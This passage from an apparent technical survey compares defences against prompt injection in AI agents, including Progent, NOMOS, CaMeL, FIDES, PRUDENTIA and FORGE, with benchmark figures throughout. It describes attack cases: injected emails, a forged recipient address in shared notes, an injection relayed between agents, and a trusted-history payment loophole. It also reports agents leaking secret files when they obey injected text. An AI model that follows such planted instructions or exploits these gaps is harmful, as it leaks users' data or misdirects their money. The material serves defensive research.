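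Yu and colleagues note that an earlier version of the Progent paper also reported a 0% attack success rate with hand-written policies. In that version, model-written policies let through 1.0% of attacks and lowered the success rate on ordinary tasks from 79.4% to 76.3%.

These figures provide little evidence about restrictions on reading, because a fixed policy in the AgentDojo tests allowed all non-sensitive read-only tools from the start. The model-written rules therefore mainly limited sending, paying and changing things.

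Yu and colleagues reran Progent on the banking tasks with a much smaller model, Google's open gemma-4-26B, and attacks succeeded in 5.6% of cases, compared with 46.5% without a defence. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. One request was to pay "like last month". Even a better model couldn't write a policy from that request that limits the recipient, because the request doesn't contain the account number, so the attacker's account number passed. Progent's rules also check only the values in a call, not their origin, which data-flow systems such as CaMeL track.

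Success on the same tasks without an attack fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Yu and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own system, but they used its public code and gave both systems the same tasks and model.

### A correction during the run

Suppose the developer in the running example watches the agent repair the migration on staging and types "leave the billing tables alone". As published, Progent updates its policy in response to tool results but not later user messages, so the correction reaches only the agent's model.

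Extending Progent to handle it would be fairly simple. A model could translate the message into a forbid rule $r$, for example one that blocks any database command naming a billing table. Because forbid rules take precedence, adding one can only remove calls:

$$A(P \cup \{r\}) = A(P) \setminus \mathrm{match}(r) \subseteq A(P)$$

The solver would classify the update as a narrowing, and it would apply from the next tool call without another prompt.

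Narrowing a policy is safer than widening it because the model's mistakes do less harm. If the new rule blocks too much, the developer soon notices, as with any missing permission. If it misses a table called `invoices`, that table is no less protected than before. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the general point that narrowing a policy leaves everything it already blocked still blocked, as long as the rest of the system is unchanged. The model can therefore look up table names in the database, even though Progent treats the database as untrusted. An attacker who planted false information there could take permissions away and stall the task, but couldn't give the agent new ones.

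If the agent's permissions are widened by mistake, it may delete something before anyone checks. An email containing injected instructions can trigger a request for wider permissions as easily as a real need can, so such requests should require the user's own approval.

The new rule also has to stay in force through later updates. If the agent finds that the migration changes `invoices`, the model may propose dropping the rule. The solver would detect an expansion, but if the approver accepts every expansion, the developer's correction disappears without notice. Progent has a safer place for such a rule, a fixed "generic" policy that it checks first. The task's own policy can't override the generic policy's prohibitions or its permissions. If the generic policy allows the read-only tools, as in the AgentDojo tests, a rule in the task's policy against reading the billing tables would have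 no effect. The correction would have to go into the generic policy as a forbid rule, and people currently write that policy by hand before the run.

### How NOMOS compiles a written policy

NOMOS reads a company's policy document once and produces rules that apply to every conversation. The compiler works in four passes:

1. A program splits the document into clauses.
2. A model proposes rules for each clause. It chooses a condition from a fixed list and names the tools that the rule should guard. The compiler repeats this five times and later keeps only the rules that a majority of the runs produced.
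3. A program checks each proposed rule against the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects the ones that cannot work.
4. A program writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

A person has to prepare the list of conditions for each domain and the code that evaluates them. The three customer-service domains in the study needed 34 conditions. The model may only complete the phrase "block when", because when an earlier version let it write rules freely, some were backwards and blocked what the policy permitted.

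The third pass was necessary. One retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent would never have been able to use any tool. Another rule, which the model wrote from the airline policy, required the customer's consent before the agent could even look up a flight.

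The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 proposed airline rules and 13% of the 53 retail ones. After the compiler merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate run with all checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A frontier model made some of the same mistakes, including writing a rule that would have refused every call in the airline domain.

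A rule can pass all these checks and still be wrong. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiled rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found this error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations from an agent without a gate. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that ended successfully. The replay runs without a model but requires recordings, which a user starting a new task doesn't have.

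### Why the gate ignores what the agent claims

The compiled rules run in a gate between the agent and its tools. The gate takes about three microseconds per decision and never calls a model. Some rules forbid a call while a condition holds, so the agent can't, for example, cancel a flight that has already departed. Others block a call until a condition holds, so the agent can't change a booking before the customer has agreed.

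To evaluate these conditions, the gate records facts only from data fields in tool results and from the user's own messages. It never treats the agent's statements as facts. An injected email may contain the sentence "the user has approved this transfer", and an agent that believes this sentence will repeat it. The agent may also be mistaken about what the user said. If its statements counted as facts, the agent could satisfy any precondition by saying it was met, and the restriction would again depend on the model.

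NOMOS can use tool results safely because its gate reads specific fields, such as an order's status, and has no model that text in the results could manipulate. Claude Code's reviewing model, by contrast, never sees tool results.

The gate also accepts each consent only once. In one recorded run, a customer approved a booking, the call failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking. The gate refused the second attempt. It requires new consent even after a minor error like this because an agent that keeps retrying can depart from what the customer approved.

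These sources of fact have weaknesses. The banking rules allow payments to anyone in the account's transaction history, so an attacker who sent the user a small payment might become an approved recipient. AgentDojo's attackers can't create transactions, so the tests don't measure this. The gate also interprets the user's messages crudely, treating any payment to a known recipient as something the user asked for. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent followed an injected instruction to pay someone already in the history.

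### Coverage, errors and task success

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations that comes with written company policies. They measured violations with separate hand-written rules covering 16 airline and 11 retail clauses, because scoring the agent with the rules the gate enforces would have been circular.

| Measure | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
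|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The agent was gemma-4-26B, and a stronger model would probably break fewer rules without a gate. But the same ten airline rules also cut Llama-3.3-70B's violations from 86.9% to 7.1% of changes.

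Neither difference in single-trial task completion is statistically significant. The airline agent became significantly more likely to complete the same task two, three or four times in a row. It also made far fewer changes, 116 compared with 353, because the gate refused 226 attempts. On retail, the number of changes stayed about the same.

The size of the improvement depends on how one interprets the policies' consent requirement. Both policies require the customer's explicit consent before a change, and the figures above assume separate consent for each change. If one consent covers several changes that the agent announced together, the rates without a gate fall to 36.8% and 13.6%, and the retail gain in tasks completed without a violation almost disappears.

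The compiler produced candidate rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. The gate doesn't enforce clauses that the compiler missed, and nothing alerts the user to the gap. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 fell under two clauses that the compiler missed, one about where a refund may go and the other about exchanging an item for itself. Most of the others came from a consent rule that should have covered changes to a customer's address but didn't.

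The gate also refused some legitimate actions. One sentence in the airline policy reads "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but the policy lets customers with these tickets upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights. The compiled rule and the hand-written rule used for scoring both blocked these upgrades, so comparing them could not have exposed the mistake. Yu and colleagues found it by having a frontier model review the refusals against the full policy.

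AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of its four areas and compiled those. This makes the security results less independent than the customer-service ones.

| Area | Attack success, no gate | Attack success, gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | Ordinary tasks completed, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
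| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

The main rule caused the collapse on Slack. It blocks the agent from messaging people or channels, or visiting web addresses, that the user hasn't named. Slack users often want the agent to act on something it finds there, such as a link to an article a colleague posted. The gate can't distinguish that link from one an attacker planted. Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of rule suits payments and bookings, where users tend to name the recipient, but is too restrictive for open-ended messaging. They published the compiled rules but not the compiler or the gate, so others can inspect the rules but can't regenerate them.

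### Two policies for "don't touch production"

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a criterion for a correct translation. The sentence and the policy must agree on every decision in every state that the system can reach. In symbols, with $S$ for the reachable states and $q$ for a request,

$$\forall s \in S\ \ \forall q:\quad N(s,q) = P(s,q)$$

where $N$ is the decision that the sentence requires and $P$ the decision that the policy gives. States matter because the right answer can change. Some companies release software by swapping their staging and live servers, and after a swap, a rule that allows everything on the old staging server allows everything on the live one.

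A program can compute $P$ but not $N$, because a sentence in ordinary language may have several reasonable readings, and any model that judges whether the sentence and policy agree is fallible. Yu and colleagues ran into this when they checked their hand-written scoring rules. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 159 of the same calls against the same clauses, and it disagreed with the rules on 77. The model made factual errors in 30 of those, but 43 were differences of interpretation, such as whether one approval covers several changes.

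For the running example, suppose the agent has a tool called `sql`, which takes the name of a database server and a mode, "read" or "write", and a tool called `git_push`. Two translators might produce these policies, both of which block anything they don't list:

| Tool | Policy 1: "touch" means change | Policy 2: "touch" includes reading |
|---|---|---|
| `sql` on `staging-db` | Allow | Allow |
| `sql` on `prod-db` | Allow if the mode is "read" | Block |
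| `git_push` | Allow | Allow |

Both are faithful to some reading of the sentence, and both would pass a check for syntax errors. A solver can compare them by searching for a request that one allows and the other blocks:

$$q \in A(P_1) \setminus A(P_2)$$

It would return a read-only query on `prod-db`, such as one that counts the orders in the live database. Without studying either policy, the developer can now decide whether the agent may run this query. The answer may rule out both policies. If the developer is happy for the agent to see the tables' structure but not customers' records, the translator has to write a third policy.

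This method finds only differences between the candidates. Both policies allow the push to the main branch that triggers a deployment, so the solver reports no difference there, and neither translator could have learned about that deployment from the sentence. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists this as an open problem called grounding, because someone has to define what a sentence's terms cover before it can be compared with a policy. The paper also calls for translators with a limit on how far the policy can differ from the sentence, but no such limit exists yet.

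### Whether a model should write the policy

A user who doesn't trust a model to obey "don't touch production" has reason to distrust its translation of that sentence into a policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* raises this objection against existing systems, most of which rely on unvalidated model output. A bad translation can be worse than a disobedient agent, because the enforcing program repeats the mistake every time, while an agent given only the sentence might notice an unusual case.

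But translation does better than the usual alternative of leaving the restriction in the prompt. Sharma (2026), in *ContextCov*, turned the instruction files of 12 software projects into 788 checks, which intercept shell commands, search the code for forbidden patterns, or examine dependencies between parts of the program. A coding agent running GPT-5.2 then worked on 300 programming tasks.

| How the agent received the rules | Final code with no violation | Tasks solved |
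|---|---|---|
| In the prompt only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| In the prompt, with a second model as critic | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| In the prompt, with ContextCov's checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The agent could correct its work up to five times after feedback from the critic or the checks, but got no such feedback in the first condition. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain, since the critic's feedback made compliance worse.

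Sharma scored the 88.3% compliance with the same checks that had given the agent its feedback, so an agent that satisfied a check counted as compliant even if the check misinterpreted the rule. People reviewed 384 violations that the checks had reported in the projects' existing code and judged 82.8% of them to be real. The review didn't measure how many violations the checks missed.

ContextCov also interprets ambiguous instructions strictly. It turns "Use pnpm" (a tool for installing JavaScript packages) into a block on three competing tools throughout the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. Sharma argues that developers can fix a false alarm by making the instruction more precise. This is reasonable for package managers, but in Dhuri's experiment an agent that read an ambiguous rule strictly failed about a third of its tests.

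The simplest way to make a translation more reliable is to let the translating model read only trusted text. Progent's first policy comes from the user's request and the tool list, and NOMOS works from the company's own document, so an attacker who plants instructions in an email can't influence either policy. The model can still misread trusted text. Policies that depend on what the agent finds, like the one for Alice's email, also need updates based on untrusted text, so Progent adds the solver and the approval step.

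### Checking the policy against an approved target

A formal check can catch misreadings only if it has a standard to compare the policy with. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) creates that standard before the model writes any policy. The system uses Cedar, a language for stating who may do what to which resource. A compiler can turn Cedar policies into logical formulas that a solver can always decide (*How We Built Cedar*, 2024).

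AutoCedar breaks the requirements into small statements, and a reviewer, who can be a person or a model, approves each one beside its source sentence. From these it calculates a floor $L$, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling $U$, the most it may allow. The finished policy has to satisfy

$$L \subseteq A(P) \subseteq U$$

If it doesn't, the solver returns a request that shows the fault, and the model tries again without being able to change the target.

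For the developer's database, the floor might contain every query on staging, and the ceiling might exclude every write to production. A read-only query on production lies between them, so Policy 1 and Policy 2 would both pass. AutoCedar then asks the developer whether the list of permitted cases is complete. If the developer says it is, the ceiling becomes the same as the floor, and only Policy 2 passes.

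Some misreadings have to be caught even earlier, when the reviewer approves the policy's vocabulary. In one example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician lets band members download her new album. If the system records only that a user has the role "band member", members of every band can download it. The system has to record which band made the album and who belongs to that band. If the reviewer approves a vocabulary that leaves this out, no later check can detect the error.

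On 200 test cases with a known correct policy, AutoCedar produced an equivalent policy in 178 (89.0%), while the same model writing the policy directly did so in 132 (66.0%). AutoCedar completed 197 of the cases, and all 19 wrong policies among them met their approved targets. The solver had checked them correctly, and the mistakes were in the targets the reviewer had approved. In 16 of the 19, the target required the policy to allow requests that it should have refused. Users may get worse results, because real documents tend to be less explicit than the requirements in these tests. Vatsa and colleagues haven't yet evaluated the system with people as reviewers.

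AutoCedar's record of which rule came from which sentence also helps with corrections. If the reviewer changes their mind about one sentence, only the statements that depend on it need new approval. AutoCedar then recalculates the target and checks the whole new policy against it. At present this works between runs of the policy writer, and Vatsa and colleagues did not test it on an agent in the middle of a task.

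### Showing the rules and testing them

Users can also inspect the translation. *Prose2Policy (P2P) (2026)* describes a pipeline that extracts the parts of a written access rule, checks them against a list of known terms, and generates and tests a policy in Rego, a widely used policy language. Its designers chose Rego partly because they expect that people without technical training can read it and give feedback. ContextCov stores each check next to the original instruction, so a developer can see how the model interpreted the rule and edit the code.

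Even so, reviewers can easily miss what a policy leaves out. A developer who looked over Policy 1 might well accept "allow `git_push`" because the agent needs it to save its work. People who write rules carefully can also get them wrong, as the hand-written rule about basic economy tickets shows.

Tests on concrete requests are easier to judge. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies (2026)* counts a policy as correct only if it compiles, passes an automatic style check, and gives the right answer both on requests it should allow and on requests it should refuse. The result depends on which requests are tested. For "don't touch production", the obvious tests are a query on staging that should succeed and a write to production that should fail, and both policies pass them. A test with the read-only query would distinguish them, but the developer has to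 supply the expected answer. A model that writes both the policy and the tests will probably use the same reading of "touch" in each.

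## CaMeL: a plan fixed in advance and limits on where data may go

Progent's rules check the values in a call but not where they came from. Information-flow control, the labelling that ActPlane applies to files and processes, can add a check on their origin. CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, combines such labels with a plan that a model writes before the agent reads any emails or web pages.

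### Two models, only one of which can act

CaMeL builds on the "dual LLM" pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in April 2023 and describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025). A privileged model takes the user's request and calls the tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the software stores the summary under a name such as `$email-summary-1`. The privileged model can then use that name to have the summary displayed to the user without reading it.

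Fixing the plan in advance works well when the request contains all the information needed to make the plan. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, gives the example of a user who wants today's schedule sent to a named boss. If the agent chooses the recipient before it opens the calendar, a malicious calendar entry can corrupt the text of the email but can't change who receives it.

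The DeepMind researchers found a gap when the recipient's address is in the untrusted text. In their example, a user asks to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and an instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document there without seeing the address.

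### How CaMeL runs a request

CaMeL keeps both models and adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan and tracks every value in it:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. It knows which tools exist but hasn't seen any of their results.
2. The interpreter runs the program. Where the program needs something from a text, such as an address, the interpreter calls the quarantined model, which returns a value of a fixed type.
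3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, although they describe data and don't grant rights as Saltzer and Schroeder's capabilities do.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a Python function. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

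*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of these policies, which allows a call to `update_password` only if the new password comes from a trusted source.

Labels have to survive when the program combines values. If $z$ is made from $x$ and $y$, it has the sources of both, and only people who may read both may read it:

$$S(z) = S(x) \cup S(y), \qquad R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

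### Sending a file to a colleague

Suppose a user writes, "Send Dana the draft lease. Her address is in Monday's meeting notes." Everyone who attended the meeting can edit the notes, including a visitor from another firm. The program has four steps:

| Step | Source of the result | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the notes | The shared notes file | Everyone at the meeting |
| Ask the quarantined model for Dana's address | The shared notes file | Everyone at the meeting |
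| Read the lease | The user's own files | The user, `dana@firm`, `omar@firm` |
| Email the lease to the address | | |

Before the last step, a policy checks that the recipient $r$ may read the attachment $d$ ($r \in R(d)$). If the notes contain `dana@firm`, the email is sent. Suppose the visitor has added a line saying that Dana has moved to `dana@firm-mail`. The quarantined model returns that address and the program runs as before, but the address isn't among the lease's permitted readers, so the interpreter refuses to send the email.

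The visitor could still have written `omar@firm`, and the lease would have gone to the wrong colleague. A rule about who may read the lease limits the damage an injection can do but does not prevent the injection. The stricter rule in Willison's account requires the recipient's address itself to be trusted. That would block the email to Omar, but also the legitimate one to Dana, because her real address comes from the same notes. Willison suggests asking the user to approve an unknown address.

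### Where a user's restriction would go

CaMeL enforces the policies it is given but doesn't derive them from the user's sentence. According to Michael and Roesner, its architecture fixes one set of policies for all users, and nobody had extended it to user-specific permissions by the time of their review. Their example is a policy that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines, which is too strict for a customer of a specialist travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number.

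If a user says "send nothing outside the company", someone could put the restriction in either of two places. One is the policy of each tool that can send data, which would then refuse any recipient outside the company. Those tools include calendar invitations, file sharing and web requests as well as email. The other is the labels. If $C$ is the set of company accounts, the harness can replace every value's readers with

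$$R'(x) = R(x) \cap C$$

and the existing rule about readers then blocks outside recipients. With labels, the company can also exempt public material, so that a brochure can still go to a customer, if that is compatible with what the user meant by "nothing". In both cases someone has to define $C$, and decide whether it includes contractors with company addresses or a mailing list with outside members.

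"Don't touch production" restricts which machines an action may change, rather than where data may go. Suppose the program contains `restart_server("prod-web-1")`. The server's name comes from the user's request and reveals no secret, so the call passes every check on sources and readers. CaMeL's policies can also inspect arguments, so a policy could refuse `restart_server` for any name on a list of production servers. But this is the same kind of tool rule that Progent uses, and someone still has to write the list.

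Labels do help with one part of that restriction. The agent might copy the live customer table into staging to reproduce a failure. If the rows are labeled as readable only by staff with production access, a policy can stop the agent from writing them to a staging database that contractors can read.

### When the user corrects the agent

Some corrections only forbid something, such as "don't send anything to Omar". The harness could add such a correction as a policy, and the interpreter would apply it from the next tool call without any change to the program.

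A correction that changes the steps needs a new program. The privileged model is allowed to read the correction, since it comes from the user, but it has no access to what the user is reacting to. If the user sees two leases on the screen and types "no, the other one", nothing in the privileged model's input shows that there are two. The privileged model has to either leave the choice to the quarantined model, which an attacker may have influenced, or ask the user for the file's name. AgentDojo, the main benchmark for these systems, gives the agent a single request at the start, so its results don't show how well CaMeL handles corrections.

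When a plan is written in advance, a program can check all of it against the user's restrictions before the agent acts. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, converts the plan into a finite set of states and examines every path through them. This lets it test whether something required will eventually happen, which Schneider showed a monitor that checks one step at a time cannot enforce. For example, if the agent must resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens, CaMeLoT rejects a plan in which any path leaves a ticket open. The guarantee covers only the plan, because a tool can still fail while the plan is running.

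CaMeLoT can also take rules from the user's own request. A model chooses among ten fixed forms and names the tools, and ordinary code then writes the formula. Two of the forms are plausible translations of "don't push until I've reviewed the change":

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{push} \Rightarrow \text{reviewed}) \qquad\qquad \mathbf{A}[\neg\text{push}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{reviewed}]$$

The first means that on every path, any push comes after a review. The second also requires every path to include a review. A plan that never pushes and never asks for a review satisfies the first but violates the second.

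Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the required state-changing tools in 85 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks. This measures how well it understood what users asked for, not what they forbade. The evidence on restrictions comes from 20 hand-built cases, only one of which used the "not until" form. The extracted rules accepted all 20 correct plans and rejected all 20 bad ones. CaMeLoT, which appeared after Michael and Roesner's review, is a step towards the user-specific version of CaMeL that they found missing.

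One CaMeLoT test shows why a checker needs a record of who set each rule. Company policy required approval before the agent cut a computer off from the network, but the user wrote, "We're short on time, so skip the approval." CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan. That was correct because the company had set the rule, but if the user had set it, the same message should have lifted it.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

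Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define the tasks that suit a fixed plan. Let $T(d)$ be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the data turns out to be $d$. The task is data-independent if some sequence works for all possible data:

$$\bigcap_{d} T(d) \neq \varnothing$$

Forwarding the latest three emails to a colleague is data-independent, because the plan can refer to the emails whatever they contain. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data-dependent, because the steps depend on what the tasks are. By their classification, about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are data-dependent, and 16 of those are in banking and Slack.

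CaMeL can handle some of these tasks because its program may contain branches, such as creating a calendar event only if an email contains a meeting request. An attacker who controls the email can influence which branch runs but can't add a new one. But the privileged model has to include every branch the task might need when it writes the program.

For a request like "Fix the failing migration", CaMeL can't choose the database command in advance. The program could pass the error message to the quarantined model and run whatever command it returns. But if the logs are untrusted, the command is untrusted too. A policy that requires trusted commands would block the repair, while one that accepts untrusted commands would let an attacker who can write to the logs influence the database.

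In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) attribute most of CaMeL's failed tasks to this early commitment. They also found that the tool descriptions had to specify the exact format of each result, because the privileged model writes code to process results it will never see. In some runs, one agent asked another for data from a particular period and received data from a nearby one. The program did not check for this, so it could continue with the wrong data.

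### How much CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Much of the drop came from the older GPT-4.1, for which the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 1.5% of cases against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL could do little to reduce the success of these attacks against the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating such models as immune, because people who adapted their attacks in a large public competition succeeded against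 every frontier model tested. They ran CaMeL with no data policies, so these results measure only the effect of the fixed plan.

Adding policies blocks more tasks. In a separate test without attacks, Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its policies and Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo. It completed 49 of the 97 tasks, failed 22 because the plan was wrong, and blocked 26. It blocked half of the banking tasks and 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, but only one of the 20 travel tasks. In real use, CaMeL could ask the user about some of these tasks instead of blocking them. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) reports a somewhat higher completion rate for CaMeL on the same benchmark, 59.8%.

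Measurements of CaMeL's overhead differ widely. In *AttriGuard* (2026), CaMeL increased the average time for an AgentDojo run under attack with Gemini 2.5 Flash from 11 seconds without a defence to 165 seconds, and used more than ten times as many input tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found a smaller increase with GPT-4o, about 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens for the median task. The two papers used different models and counting methods, so neither set of figures is a reliable guide to CaMeL's overhead with a current model.

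### Where the guarantee stops

A group of agents isn't necessarily safe when each one runs CaMeL separately. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked an orchestrating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants on Slack. A second agent fetched the applicants from a database in which the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The orchestrator included the summary, which contained the instruction, in its request to a third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and added the email to its plan.

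The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and data keeps its labels when it passes between agents. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL in the tests, but it lowered success on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

Information can also leak through the plan's decisions. If a program sends one message when a secret file contains a certain name and a different one when it doesn't, the choice of message reveals whether the name is in the file, even if neither message quotes it. CaMeL's interpreter misses some of these dependencies. Refusals can also leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a plan in which an agent with CaMeL-style labels handles private notes. In this plan, an attacker who can see the arguments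 of refused requests learns something about the notes whenever the quarantined model's answer depends on the notes, but seeing only which tool was refused is harmless. Developers whose harness logs refusals should therefore be careful about who can read the log.

### FIDES and questions with few possible answers

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the plan change during the task. It labels data by trust and by who may read it. Its planning model sees trusted results directly, while the harness stores untrusted ones as variables that the model can pass to tools without reading.

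The model can also open a variable. From then on, the harness treats everything the model does as influenced by untrusted text and blocks consequential actions such as payments. For example, an agent that has read a hostile web page can still answer a question about it but can't transfer money.

To avoid losing those permissions, the agent can send the quarantined model a question with a limited set of answers. If a user wants a calendar event when any of three emails requests a meeting, the agent sends the question "Is there a request?" and receives only "yes" or "no". If the answer is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which the agent passes to the calendar tool. An answer chosen from $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, so "yes" or "no" carries at most one, too little to contain an injected instruction. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer,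 so the policy must specify which actions may depend on it.

Longer answers are riskier even in a strict format. The design-patterns paper that Willison reviews proposes showing a coding agent only the method names of untrusted software, each limited to 30 characters. Willison suspects that a name such as `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance()`, which spells out a command for deleting files, could still cause trouble.

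On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent, using GPT-4o for both. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Area | Data-dependent tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies enforced | FIDES, policies enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
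| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of the task completions lost to the policies, except in travel, where the policies rarely blocked the ordinary agent and the variables only made the tasks harder for FIDES. OpenAI's o1, a later reasoning model, handled the variables better and completed 68% of the travel tasks.

Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. With policies enforced, none succeeded against either agent, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases they considered misjudged or that the policies allowed. Some of the excluded attacks changed only the text of an answer. For example, an email can still cause the quarantined model to write an empty summary, and FIDES will deliver it.

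FIDES can be expensive for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports model costs of $5.40 for CaMeL and $76.07 for FIDES on 17 such tasks.

### PRUDENTIA and the number of approvals

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that comparisons like the one above are unfair to FIDES. In those comparisons, the ordinary agent acts freely, whereas many products ask the user before each consequential action. Labels can reduce the number of questions, because the harness needs to ask only when an action fails the policy.

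Their system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and tells the planning model which policies apply, so the model can look for a plan that satisfies them. It also lets the user endorse data. Suppose a harmless email lists ten jobs for the agent. Under FIDES, the agent opens the email, loses its permissions and must ask for approval ten times. Under PRUDENTIA, the user can endorse the email once, the harness relabels it as trusted, and the agent does all ten jobs.

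With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asked before every consequential action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES across the completed tasks (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

Kolluri and colleagues counted the points where a user would have had to decide and assumed approval each time, without testing any human participants. A user may well give one decision about an email more attention than ten decisions about actions, but a mistake also has worse consequences. If the user overlooks an injected instruction in the email, endorsing the email makes that instruction trusted too.

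Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users release private data in the same way. Whether private data may go somewhere depends heavily on the situation, so PRUDENTIA asks the user about the particular call.

Michael and Roesner credit PRUDENTIA with letting users influence policies while the agent runs. But endorsing data and approving a call both relax an existing policy. Neither lets the user add a restriction such as "send nothing outside the company".

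### FORGE and rules about history

FORGE does accept new restrictions. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe it as a monitor that leaves the agent free to plan as it goes. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with links from each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. Before each action, FORGE checks this history against rules in Datalog, a logic language for databases. One rule reads:

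`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

It blocks an action `a` if `a` sends something outside, untrusted input may have influenced it, and it may carry sensitive data. Further rules spread the last two properties along the links in the graph. "Send nothing outside the company" is simpler and needs only the first condition:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a).`

Another kind of rule blocks a protected action unless the history contains an approval, which suits "ask me before you delete anything". FORGE checks the rules at each action, so a correction could in principle become a new rule during the task, but the rule would have to reach the monitor by a route the agent can't use.

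Like ActPlane's labels, the graph is conservative. FORGE treats everything in a model's conversation as influencing its next message, so once an agent has read an untrusted document and a secret one, the longer rule blocks all its later external emails.

In a small test, GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document that contained an injected instruction. With only a prompt telling it not to leak data, it sent top-secret files to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE it sent them in none, and it still completed the harmless version of the task every time.

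Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on AgentDojo by adding it to an agent whose prompt repeated the user's request as a defence. Attack success fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. With a conventional information-flow policy, security was similar but the agent completed only 33.2% of tasks. FORGE increased the median running time by about 6%.

### Who writes the policies and answers the prompts

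The CaMeL paper acknowledges, in a passage that Willison quotes, that users have to specify and maintain the system's policies and may tire of its questions. Willison says that "Anything that requires end users to think about security policies" makes him nervous, because he struggles with them himself after two decades of work on application security. Anthropic's study of approval prompts supports the worry about fatigue.

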